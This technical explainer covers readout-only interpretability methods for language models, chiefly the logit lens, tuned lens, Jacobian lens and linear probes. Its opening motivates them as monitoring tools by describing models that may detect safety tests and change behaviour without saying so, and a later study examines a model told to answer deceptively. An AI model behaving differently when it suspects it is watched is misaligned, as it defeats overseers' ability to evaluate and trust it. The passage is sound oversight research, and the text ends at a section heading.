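# Readout-only methods for interpreting mid-layer representations in language models

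## What a readout of a language model's middle layers is

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. It computes these scores through a few dozen layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers that a person can't interpret by reading them. A readout converts one of these lists into something a person can understand, most often a ranked list of words. A readout-only method does this without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what each layer computes.

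The simplest such method is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. The most heavily tested is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A lens expresses the contents of a middle layer as scores over the model's vocabulary.

People want readouts because models compute a good deal that they never write down. For example, a model may detect signs that it is in a safety test and behave differently as a result. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models in scenarios that check whether an AI agent will misbehave, and found that most of them hardly ever mentioned a test in writing. A model might not mention the test because it never detected it, or it might detect the test and change its behaviour without writing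 about it. Someone who monitors only the output cannot tell which happened, but someone who also examines the middle layers might.

### One prompt, from text to scores

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a language model first splits it into tokens, the words and word fragments in its fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, the OpenAI model that *interpreting GPT* examined, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 numbers. Newer models are bigger but work the same way.

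The vectors then pass through the layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "is" can take up something from the vector at "webs". The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives; each computes an update and adds it. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, the opening page of a course on interpreting models, writes this in simplified form as

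x₁ = x₀ + attention₁(x₀) + MLP₁(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + attention₂(x₁) + MLP₂(x₁)

and so on to the last layer. The running sum x is the residual stream. There is one such vector at each token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. An activation is the value of that vector at one layer and one position. If the spider prompt comes to eleven tokens, a model with 48 layers computes 528 activations on the way to its answer.

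After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row produces the score for its token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The scores for the next token come from the vector at the final position, "is". For this prompt, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives "8" the highest score.

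The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, yet the obvious way to reach 8 is to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. "Spider" is then an intermediate concept. A model might instead have memorised a direct link from "webs" and "legs" to "8", so the intermediate step needs to be established. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, points out that whatever one layer passes to the next has to go through the residual stream. If the model does identify the spider in one layer and use that result in a later one, the result must therefore be in the residual stream.

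The same review gives a reason to expect a common format. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", before it has processed "plays the sport of". It writes both "basketball" and "Chicago" to the residual stream in case later computations need them. Since many later computations might use "basketball", and the same concept applies to other players, an efficient model would represent it the same way each time. The review notes that this argument doesn't cover concepts that only one later circuit uses. These don't need a shared format, so a general-purpose readout could miss them.

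*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, fed a similar prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, and applied two lenses to the last position at each layer. The logit lens gave fillers such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers, then "spider" and "legs" after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, followed by words for body parts. The lenses differ in how they translate a middle layer into the vocabulary, but the raw result of both is a short list of words for each layer and position.

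### Concepts as directions

A lens can pick out "spider" only if the concept leaves a consistent trace in the activation. Most researchers assume that this trace is a direction. For an activation of 1,600 numbers, a direction is a fixed pattern of 1,600 numbers. The inner product of the activation and this pattern (multiply the numbers pairwise and add the results) measures how much of the concept is present. Early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalized the idea by writing an activation as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one feature of the input and each x is that feature's strength.

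This idea, the linear representation hypothesis, is partly false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For example, several models place the days of the week around a circle. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, and evidence for one concept in one model does not carry over to other concepts or models. The survey also notes that the main mathematical arguments for linear structure cover only the last layer, just before the unembedding, so the case for the middle layers rests on experiments.

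One of those experiments shows that a readout can miss information in an activation because it tests for the wrong concept. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and then fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect one chosen concept in an activation. Probes for "white piece" against "black piece" reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence that the model did not represent the board linearly. Probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%, which showed that the model did represent the board linearly, but in terms the researchers had not tried at first.

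A model may have more features to represent than its space has perpendicular directions. A space of 1,600 dimensions has only 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, and GPT-2's vocabulary alone is thirty times larger. The space has far more directions that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, a network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, the network stored extra features in directions that were not perpendicular, which they call superposition. This causes interference, because an active feature also looks like a slight activation of its neighbours.

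Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many concepts superposition can fit into a given number of dimensions. Suppose there are m concepts, of which at most k are active at once, each with a strength between −1 and 1. Reading one concept returns its true strength plus a small error from every other active concept, in proportion to the overlap between their directions. If every overlap is below ε/k, the errors add up to less than ε. Randomly chosen directions meet that condition once the number of dimensions d is on the order of k² log m / ε². Because d grows with the logarithm of m, doubling the dimensions roughly squares the number of concepts that fit.

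The proof assumes that few concepts are active at once, and reading by inner product requires even fewer. Garg et al. show that any linear reader needs d to grow almost as fast as k², while a nonlinear decoder could manage with about k log(m/k). Linear readers take little compute and are easy to interpret, but they are prone to crosstalk, which may account for some of the stray words in a lens's list.

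### Reading and writing

A readout copies an activation and computes something from the copy, so the model's output stays the same. Some readouts must first be fitted to data, which is also done without changing the model. Anthropic computed the J-lens from a thousand prompts, and a linear probe needs labelled examples.

Writing means changing an activation partway through a run and letting the remaining layers continue from the changed value. Injection adds a direction to the activation, ablation removes the content along a direction, and a swap exchanges the content along one direction for that along another. Writing changes the run while still leaving the weights unchanged. "Readout-only" describes how a researcher obtains the words, but testing whether those words mean anything usually requires writing.

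In an example from Northeastern University's course, the logit lens often produces English words in the middle layers when a model translates from French to Chinese. The model may be using English as an intermediate language, or the unembedding, which was trained on mostly English text, might turn almost any vector into English tokens. More logit lens readouts would only produce more English words. Editing the supposed English content and checking the Chinese output could help decide between the two explanations.

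Writing a concept into a model's activations raises a separate problem, because the best vector for reading a concept can differ from the vector the model uses to represent it. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with "cat" and "happy". Suppose the model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). The vector (1, −1) reads "cat" without interference, because its inner product with "cat" is 1 and with "happy" is 0. But a researcher who injects (1, −1) to add "cat" adds two units of "cat" and subtracts one unit of "happy". In high dimensions, the two vectors for a single concept can even be nearly perpendicular, although they must almost coincide if all the vectors have a length close to one.

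The J-lens could have this problem because *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the same lens vectors to detect a concept and to inject it. For a related reason, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that the lens's errors will do more harm in editing than in reading. An imprecise vector removes only part of a concept, and adding it to the model's activations also adds its error.

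### Reportability, steerability and causal relevance

Suppose a readout names a concept. Three further properties are worth testing, and they need not come together.

Content is reportable if the model can state it when asked. Anthropic's researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer.

A readout is steerable if shifting the model's activations along the readout's direction changes the output in the predicted way. Lee and colleagues recount a well-known case in which researchers strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, and the model wrote more about the bridge.

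The content of a readout is causally relevant if the model's own computation uses it. For the spider prompt, replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the top answer from 8 to 6. Steering is weaker evidence of causal relevance. If injecting a bridge direction makes a recipe drift towards San Francisco, the later layers evidently respond to that direction, but the model may not use it when writing the recipe without the injection.

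A readout can identify content that affects a model's output on one task but not on another. Anthropic's researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 text in Spanish without naming the language, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens at similar rates across various tasks. They then replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The same pattern held over eight passages. The J-lens had correctly shown that "Spanish" was present, and the model could report it, but the continuation did not depend on it, so the model must have drawn on some other trace of the language.

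Linear probes run into the same problem more often, because fitting one requires only that the concept be recoverable from the activation. A probe can even score well by memorising which words go with which label (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026), so researchers check how well it learns random labels. A direction that passes this check may still be unused by the model, because a representation can be readable from the activations without any causal connection to the output (*Representation Without Control*, 2026).

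In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can decode and what affects a model's output. They took a probe for truth and falsehood in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer factual questions deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, to split the model's activations into many separate features. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's True/False answer. Twelve features appeared in the top hundred of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. The study tested one probe in one model, but the ordering also held on held-out data.

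A direction can also detect a concept well but steer the model poorly. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested 50 concepts in four open models and found that the effect of a small push along a direction depends on three conditions. The later layers must be sensitive to that direction, the concept's words must already have some probability in the context, and the push must favour those words over others. At a typical point in a run, the later layers were sensitive mainly to about 23 to 47 directions, or about 1% of the dimensions. When Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to these directions, steering improved by 17% to 118% depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. The sensitive directions also change with context, and a direction that promotes its concept in one sentence can suppress it in another.

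## How the logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens are built

During training, a language model's unembedding only ever receives vectors from the last layer. A vector from a middle layer still lacks everything the remaining layers would add. If F stands for a layer's update, the final vector is

h_final = h_ℓ + F_{ℓ+1} + F_{ℓ+2} + … + F_L

where h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ and L is the last layer. A lens replaces all of these updates with something simpler and then applies the model's own last steps, normalisation and unembedding. The logit lens leaves the updates out. The tuned lens puts a linear map in their place, fitted so that the result resembles the model's final prediction. The J-lens uses the average effect that a small change in the activation has on the final vector.

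### The logit lens

The formula is

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where W_U is the unembedding and norm is the rescaling that the model performs just before it. The method needs no fitting, and reading one activation takes one multiplication by the unembedding.

The logit lens can fail even when a model's middle layers hold the right information. *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical model that does the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer. It would give the same answers, but applying the unembedding to its middle layers would produce gibberish. Real transformers are unlikely to behave this way for two reasons. Each layer adds to its input, so the coordinates stay the same by default. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

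The same post describes a case where the answer appears surprisingly late. GPT-2's input contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later began the phrase again. The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked poorly until the very last layers. The model seems to have retrieved it from earlier in the text only at that point. A lens applied at one position can therefore miss information represented at another.

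Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens worked much worse on models other than GPT-2. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction at more than half the layers was often the input token.

The logit lens is also biased towards some words regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over a large sample and compared them with the model's average output probabilities. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits. A word may therefore appear in a logit lens list because of the lens's bias.

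Part of the problem is that the missing updates do not average to zero, so leaving them out shifts every activation in the same way. A few coordinates also have very large values at some layers but not others, and the overall geometry of the activations gradually changes with depth.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected for the shift with a constant vector b and for the drift with a matrix A, both fitted separately for each layer:

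tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

Fitting starts from the identity map, so the tuned lens initially equals the logit lens. The model then processes ordinary text with its weights fixed, and the fitting procedure adjusts A and b to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities at each position. Belrose and colleagues ran 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total.

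The tuned lens keeps the model's own unembedding and fits only the map applied before it. With GPT-2's dimensions, the map's matrix A has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding for each layer would have 80 million. Fitting new unembeddings took longer and often gave worse predictions. A tuned lens can also work on related models. One fitted on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA, as a lens fitted on Vicuna itself.

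The tuned lens's training target makes intermediate concepts harder to find. On the spider prompt, the target at every layer is the model's final answer, "8". If an activation contains "spider", a map that turns it into a high score for "8" therefore achieves a lower loss than one that gives "spider" a high score. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the tuned lens tends to show the final output instead of the intermediate concept.

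Anthropic's researchers found that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, A was close to the identity and the tuned lens owed its advantage over the logit lens to b. Since b is the same for every input, the improvement at those layers didn't come from the activation and gave no information about the particular text.

### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens starts from a different question: if an activation changed slightly, how would the final vector change? Suppose the activation at layer ℓ and position t changes by a small amount δ. The final vector at a position t′ then changes by approximately

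(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a square table of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in coordinate i of the final vector for each unit of change in coordinate j of the activation. The J-lens uses the average of this table over many prompts, over all source positions t, and over the current and later target positions t′:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, with t′ ≥ t

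J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The averaging is meant to cancel effects specific to one prompt and keep those that recur across prompts. The rows of W_U J_ℓ are the lens vectors, one for each token. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of its lens vector with the activation.

Setting J to the identity gives back the logit lens. *J-Lens* (2026), a replication attempt on GPT-2, checked this numerically and found no difference between the two outputs. The identity is also a large part of any real J, because each layer passes its input along and adds to it. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* compared Jacobians from an untrained and a fully trained version of the same model. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.509. It fell to 0.008 when the identity part was removed. Two J-lenses can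 therefore look similar just because both contain the identity.

Anthropic's algorithm computes J for all layers together:

1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Pick one coordinate of the final vector and add up its values over all positions. Use backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, to find how this sum depends on every stored activation. Later tokens cannot influence earlier ones, so the result for position t includes only effects on position t and the positions after it.
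3. Average the result over the source positions. This gives one row of the prompt's Jacobian at each layer.
4. Repeat for every coordinate of the final vector, which fills in the remaining rows.
5. Do the same for the other prompts, 1,000 in Anthropic's default recipe, and average the matrices.

Anthropic's published code, *jacobian-lens*, confirms that the procedure sums over target positions, although the formula averages over them. With prompts of equal length, this is the same as weighting all pairs of positions equally and multiplying the result by a constant. The normalisation step removes the constant, so the ranking of words stays the same.

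### A two-dimensional example

In a simplified model with two dimensions, two tokens and no normalisation, suppose the unembedding vector for "spider" is (1, 0) and the one for "eight" is (0, 1). If a middle-layer activation is h = (0.2, 1.0), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0.2 and "eight" a score of 1.0, so its top token is "eight".

Now suppose that the corpus for fitting the J-lens contains two prompts, with these Jacobians:

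J₁ = [[0, 1], [1, 1]]

J₂ = [[0, 1], [1, −1]]

Multiplying the activation by each one gives

J₁h = (1.0, 0.2 + 1.0) = (1.0, 1.2)

J₂h = (1.0, 0.2 − 1.0) = (1.0, −0.8)

The lens outputs "eight" with the first prompt's Jacobian alone and "spider" with the second's. The average of the two Jacobians is [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which maps h to (1.0, 0.2), so the lens outputs "spider".

In both prompts, raising the second coordinate of the activation raises the score for "spider" by the same amount. It also raises the score for "eight" in the first prompt but lowers it in the second. Perhaps the first prompt is a question about how many legs the animal has, while a number is unlikely to come next in the second. The opposite effects on "eight" cancel in the average, and the effect on "spider" remains. The logit lens went wrong because this layer stores "spider" in the coordinate that the unembedding uses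 for "eight".

The cancellation depends on the corpus. If both prompts had the Jacobian J₁, the average would also be J₁ and the lens would output "eight". Averaging removes associations that vary between texts, but an association that holds in most of them remains and can put a related word on the list.

### Jacobians for a single prompt or relation

A Jacobian from a single prompt is useful for explaining that prompt's output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, made such explanations almost exact. Golden computed the transformer's nonlinear parts for one input, including the normalisation scale factor, the MLP gates and the attention weights, and treated them as constants when taking derivatives. Unlike the ordinary Jacobian, the resulting "detached Jacobian", multiplied by the input vectors, reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error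 of about one in a million.

A detached Jacobian is valid only for the input it was computed from, so each new text needs a new one. Its strongest output directions also tend to decode to the token the model is about to predict. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continued with "most", the decoded tokens included "most" and "one". *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses per-prompt derivatives to estimate how strongly each input token influences a prediction.

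Hernandez and colleagues had earlier used Jacobians to build a separate map for each relation from a few examples of it. Their map for "plays the instrument", for instance, takes the model's representation of Miles Davis to "trumpet". The J-lens instead averages Jacobians over unrelated text and maps to the whole vocabulary.

### Choices within the J-lens recipe

The formula uses the final layer, but for Sonnet 4.5 Anthropic used the output of the penultimate layer. Including the final layer sometimes added stray tokens to the lists. Anthropic's researchers suspect this layer mostly adjusts the next-token probabilities and contains less meaning.

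Including later target positions seems to matter more. In the Michael Jordan example, "basketball" is unlikely to come straight after "Jordan" but plausible a little later, and a derivative for the current position alone would largely miss this. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* cites Anthropic's comparison, in which J-lenses restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. The review adds that Anthropic's researchers still found the restricted version more readable than the logit lens in earlier layers, a difference their scores may not measure well. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) notes that sensitivity varies between pairs of positions, which a single averaged matrix cannot show.

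Another variant holds the attention pattern fixed when computing derivatives. A change in an activation can alter both the information that attention moves and the positions it takes information from, and fixing the pattern excludes the second effect. In Anthropic's tests, this variant found intermediate concepts about as well as the default, and removing its directions sometimes affected the output more than removing the default's. Neither using medians instead of means nor restricting the kinds of text changed the results much.

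In Anthropic's tests, a J-lens estimated from ten prompts beat the logit lens and tuned lens, and using up to 1,000 prompts brought modest further gains. *Anthropic's J-lens* (2026), an engineering analysis on GPT-2-medium, found that the estimation error shrank with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many. The error at layer 4 was about four times that at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about sixteen times as many prompts to be equally precise.

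Using more prompts reduces the noise in J but can't make the later layers linear. On GPT-2-medium, the raw J-lens predicted the next token less well than the logit lens. A few directions in J were about ten times as strong as the plain pass-through of the residual stream, and they favoured grammar and punctuation over meaning. Adding a multiple of the identity to J helped, and at layer 12 the corrected lens did better than the logit lens (0.294 against 0.275). This is weak evidence for changing the method on larger models, because the J-lens isn't meant for next-token prediction and some of the samples had only 32 items.

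Small coding mistakes are a more practical worry because they are hard to spot in the output. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* went through four wrong versions, all of which produced plausible numbers. One mistake was to record the vector entering a layer, when the official code records the one leaving it. The result still matched a published lens for another model with a cosine similarity of 0.96, close enough to 1 that the difference could pass for noise. The corrected code reached 0.998. For comparison, two fits of the correct recipe on separate sets of 25 prompts agreed to 0.987. The corrected code also leaves out the first four positions, as well as the last one, which has no later tokens to affect.

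### What fitting and reading cost

The J-lens needs much less text than the tuned lens, 128,000 tokens in the default recipe against about 66 million. But it needs much more computation per token, because each coordinate of the final vector requires its own backward pass. Software can run these passes in batches. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* processed 64 coordinates at a time for Inkling, an open model with about 950 billion parameters and vectors of 6,144 numbers, so each prompt took 96 batched passes. *jspace-lenses* (2026) fitted a lens for a small coding model overnight on a laptop.

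| Model | Parameters | Prompts | Hardware | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 355 million | 100 | one L4 GPU | 40 minutes | *Anthropic's J-lens* |
| DeepSeek Coder | 1.3 billion | 40 | Apple M4 laptop | about 6 hours | *jspace-lenses* |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 4 | eight H200 GPUs | about 1 hour | *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* |
| Inkling | about 950 billion | 250 | sixteen H200 GPUs | 18.6 hours | *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* |

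These times depend on the software as well as on model size. Inkling is more than twice as large as the Qwen model, but each prompt took about 9 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 15 minutes for Qwen.

A method that takes less compute replaces the separate coordinates with random mixtures of them. Each backward pass gives a noisy estimate of the whole Jacobian, and the noise shrinks as the estimates accumulate. Another collection named *jspace-lenses* (2026) used 32 mixtures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the exact method needs 4,096 coordinates. Many users don't need to fit a lens themselves, because Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens*, part of a public site for exploring model internals, offers fitted lenses for 36 open models, the largest being Llama 70B.

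Applying a lens to a single prompt takes little computation, but the computation adds up for anyone monitoring every token. On GPT-2-medium, scoring the full vocabulary at one layer takes about 17% as much computation as running the model, and scoring it at all 24 layers takes about four times as much as running the model. Nearly all of this computation is in the unembedding, so the logit lens takes almost as much.

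The engineering analysis reduces the overhead by computing the lens vectors in advance for a watchlist of tokens. Checking 1,000 tokens at five layers then adds less than 2% overhead. According to the analysis, the raw scores should be used without softmax, which forces the scores on the list to add up to one. With softmax, some word on a watchlist of violent words would get a high probability even when the user had asked about the weather.

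### J-space and sparse decomposition

Each layer has one lens vector for every token in the vocabulary. This is far more vectors than the layer has dimensions, so the same activation can be written as a weighted sum of them in infinitely many ways. Anthropic's researchers narrowed the choice by allowing only a few vectors (usually up to 25) and no negative weights. The J-space is the set of activations that such sums can produce.

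The J-space is a union of cones, one for each choice of 25 lens vectors. It is not a linear subspace, because adding two of its members may give a vector that needs 50 lens vectors and so falls outside it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) instead uses "J-space" to mean the range of layers in which the J-lens works best.

An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set. Finding it exactly would mean checking every choice of 25 vectors, so Anthropic approximates it with gradient pursuit. The algorithm first picks the lens vector with the largest inner product with the activation, sets its weight, and subtracts the weighted vector from the activation. It then looks for the vector that best matches what is left. As it adds vectors, it readjusts the earlier weights.

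Gradient pursuit can choose different words from the ones with the highest scores. Suppose three lens vectors are "spider" = (1, 0), "spiders" = (0.8, −0.6) and "legs" = (0, 1), and the activation is (1.0, 0.4). The scores are 1.0 for "spider", 0.56 for "spiders" and 0.4 for "legs", so the top two words are "spider" and "spiders". Gradient pursuit also picks "spider" first, but it then subtracts (1, 0) from the activation, which leaves (0, 0.4). On this remainder "spiders" scores −0.24 and "legs" scores 0.4, so the algorithm picks "legs" next. These two different concepts together account for the whole activation.

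Even this answer isn't unique, because 1.25 × "spiders" + 1.15 × "legs" gives exactly the same activation. The algorithm chose "spider" because it greedily takes the best match at each step, and the arithmetic doesn't show that the model built the activation that way.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses both gradient pursuit and ranking by inner product to describe directions in a model. Gradient pursuit finds a small set of words that together reconstruct a direction. Ranking by inner product also shows the words the direction points away from, which gradient pursuit leaves out because it doesn't use negative weights.

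*J-Space* bases the limit of 25 on a test in which Anthropic's researchers kept adding lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction by less than a random direction of the same size would. In the middle layers, the median stopping point was about 25, where the lens vectors accounted for at most about a tenth of the variance in the activations. The list therefore omits most of what an activation contains, though variance is a poor measure of how much each part matters to the model's computation.

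Both lists can also contain only single tokens from the model's vocabulary. "Photosynthesis" takes several tokens, so the J-lens can show only a fragment of it, such as "phot". Anthropic's template lens tries to solve this problem with directions for whole words.

### Linear probes

A linear probe computes the probability that its concept is present as

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a direction, b is a single number, and σ converts the result into a probability. To build a probe for Spanish, a researcher collects passages in Spanish and in other languages, runs the model on them, and stores the activations from one layer. Logistic regression then finds the w and b that best separate the two groups. A simpler version uses the difference between the two groups' average activations as the direction.

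Training a probe takes little computation. It needs one forward pass per example and fits d + 1 numbers, whereas a tuned lens or J-lens has a d × d matrix for each layer. Most of the work goes into preparing the labelled examples, and each new concept needs a new set. If all the Spanish passages happen to be about food, the probe may learn to detect food instead of Spanish.

Apart from the sigmoid σ and the bias b, a probe does the same arithmetic as a lens that scores a single token, but the two get their directions differently. The J-lens vector for "Spanish" is computed from the average effect of activations on the model's tendency to produce that word, which requires no examples of Spanish text. A probe's direction is learned from whatever separates the labelled groups, whether or not it affects the output.

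The check with random labels goes back to the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. Suppose a probe is trained to detect parts of speech. The control task assigns each word a fixed, random category, so "run" might always belong to category 7. A probe can learn these categories only by memorising them, so if it does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one, it may have memorised the real labels too. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. A large gap makes it more likely that the activations themselves represent parts of speech.

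Belrose and colleagues avoided human labels for this reason and fitted the tuned lens to the model's own predictions. The J-lens has no labels to memorise either. But a probe can test for something that no single word expresses, such as whether a passage contradicts an earlier one, if someone thinks to test for it and can collect examples.

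## What theory says an averaged derivative measures

The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace a model's remaining layers with a matrix. The tuned lens, built by Belrose and colleagues, is a form of regression, so its matrix includes whatever the later layers tend to compute. The J-lens instead averages derivatives, which measure the effect of changing the activation alone.

### Regression and derivatives

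Suppose the final score for a word is y = a + c, where a comes from the activation being read and c comes from other token positions. Suppose also that c averages 2a in ordinary text. A regression of y on a then gives a slope of 3, which is good for forecasting, because y averages about 3 when a = 1. But if a researcher raises a by one unit and leaves the other positions alone, y rises by only 1. This is the derivative, and it is the right measure of what the activation contributes.

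According to the outside review that Anthropic invited, the J-lens works better than the tuned lens because it picks up fewer of the related concepts that the model computes later. When a model's middle layers represent "basketball", its final layer often contains related concepts, and the tuned lens, which is a regression, attributes these to the activation too. The J-lens measures the effect of a tiny increase in "basketball", which is too small to set off the further processing that a strong signal would cause. The argument is idealised, because neurons that are already active pass on even a tiny change, so the J-lens still picks up common associations such as the one from "spider" to "eight".

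*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an exact formula for the gap between the two slopes. When a researcher adds a fixed direction to an activation, the gap has two parts. One comes from curvature, because a straight line fitted across many prompts need not have the average local slope. The other comes from omitted variables, which are things that vary along with a and affect y separately. The omitted variable c accounts for the whole gap of 2 in the example above. More text would not necessarily help, because observations alone can't determine the effect of a change along a direction in which the activations never vary.

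Guo and colleagues tested features in four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the median derivative was only 3% to 5% of the regression slope. Small steering steps changed the output by almost exactly the amount the derivative predicted. When the researchers removed single features, the derivative predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, while the regression did so in 17% to 35%. In many of its misses, the regression predicted no change because it used only the last token position and the feature was active elsewhere.

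These derivatives came from single prompts or small groups of prompts with the same answer and length. The results suggest that derivatives predict the effects of interventions better than regression does, but they don't show whether this holds for a derivative averaged over a thousand unrelated texts.

### The J-lens as a forecast of later output

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* argues that the derivative and the regression agree under certain conditions. It takes as its target y the average of the final vectors at the current and later positions. The best linear prediction of y from an activation h has the slope

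W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

By Stein's lemma, if h is Gaussian and y is a smooth function of h, the average derivative of y equals W*. The J-lens would then show what the model can be expected to output over the coming tokens.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that activations in transformers are far from Gaussian, since a few coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* accounts for this and gives a formula for the resulting bias. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, both this bias and the error from nonlinearity were smaller in layers closer to the output, which would help explain why the J-lens does badly in early layers.

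Outliers may also explain some of the poor results on GPT-2. In *J-Lens*, the failed replication on that model, the top five words were all filler such as commas and spaces, and their weights traced back to two known outlier coordinates. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the typical rank of the target word in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still did far better.

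A second problem would remain even if activations were Gaussian. Stein's lemma treats y as a function of h alone, but the final vector also depends on other positions. In the earlier example, the average of y for a given a is 3a, whose derivative is 3, which matches the regression. Backpropagation holds c fixed and gives 1. Since the J-lens uses backpropagation, "expected future output" describes a regression better than it describes the J-lens.

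The paper's measurements do not depend on this argument. To find which pairs of positions contribute most to the average, the paper computed the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair, which it calls energy. A small share of pairs held most of the energy, and the concentration increased with depth. Many of the strongest pairs linked a position to itself or to one close by, so they mainly concerned the next few tokens. Others involved particular positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. The paper calls the first group short horizons and the second sparse concepts.

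If the remaining pairs are mostly noise, leaving them out should give a better lens. The researchers fitted J-lenses to Qwen3-8B on 200 texts, using different subsets of pairs, and tested them on six kinds of task with known intermediate concepts. They scored each lens by counting the combinations of layer and position at which the concept appeared among the top ten words.

| Position pairs used | Average score |
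|---|---|
| All | 18.71 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.60 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.14 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 |
| Each position with itself only | 17.07 |
| All except each position with itself | 15.02 |

Keeping the strongest 20% raised the score by 18%. The gain was largest for multilingual prompts (40.07 to 48.40), while the score fell slightly for questions that take several steps of factual recall (16.58 to 16.35). The score also rises if a lens shows the same concept at more layers of a prompt where it had already succeeded, and wrong words don't lower it. The filter may therefore make concepts show up at more layers without finding them in more prompts.

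The last two rows are evidence against a clean division between short horizons and sparse concepts. A lens fitted only on each position's effect on itself, and not on later tokens, kept 91% of the full score. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that such a lens barely beats the logit lens, though the two tests used different models and scores.

### Which directions survive averaging

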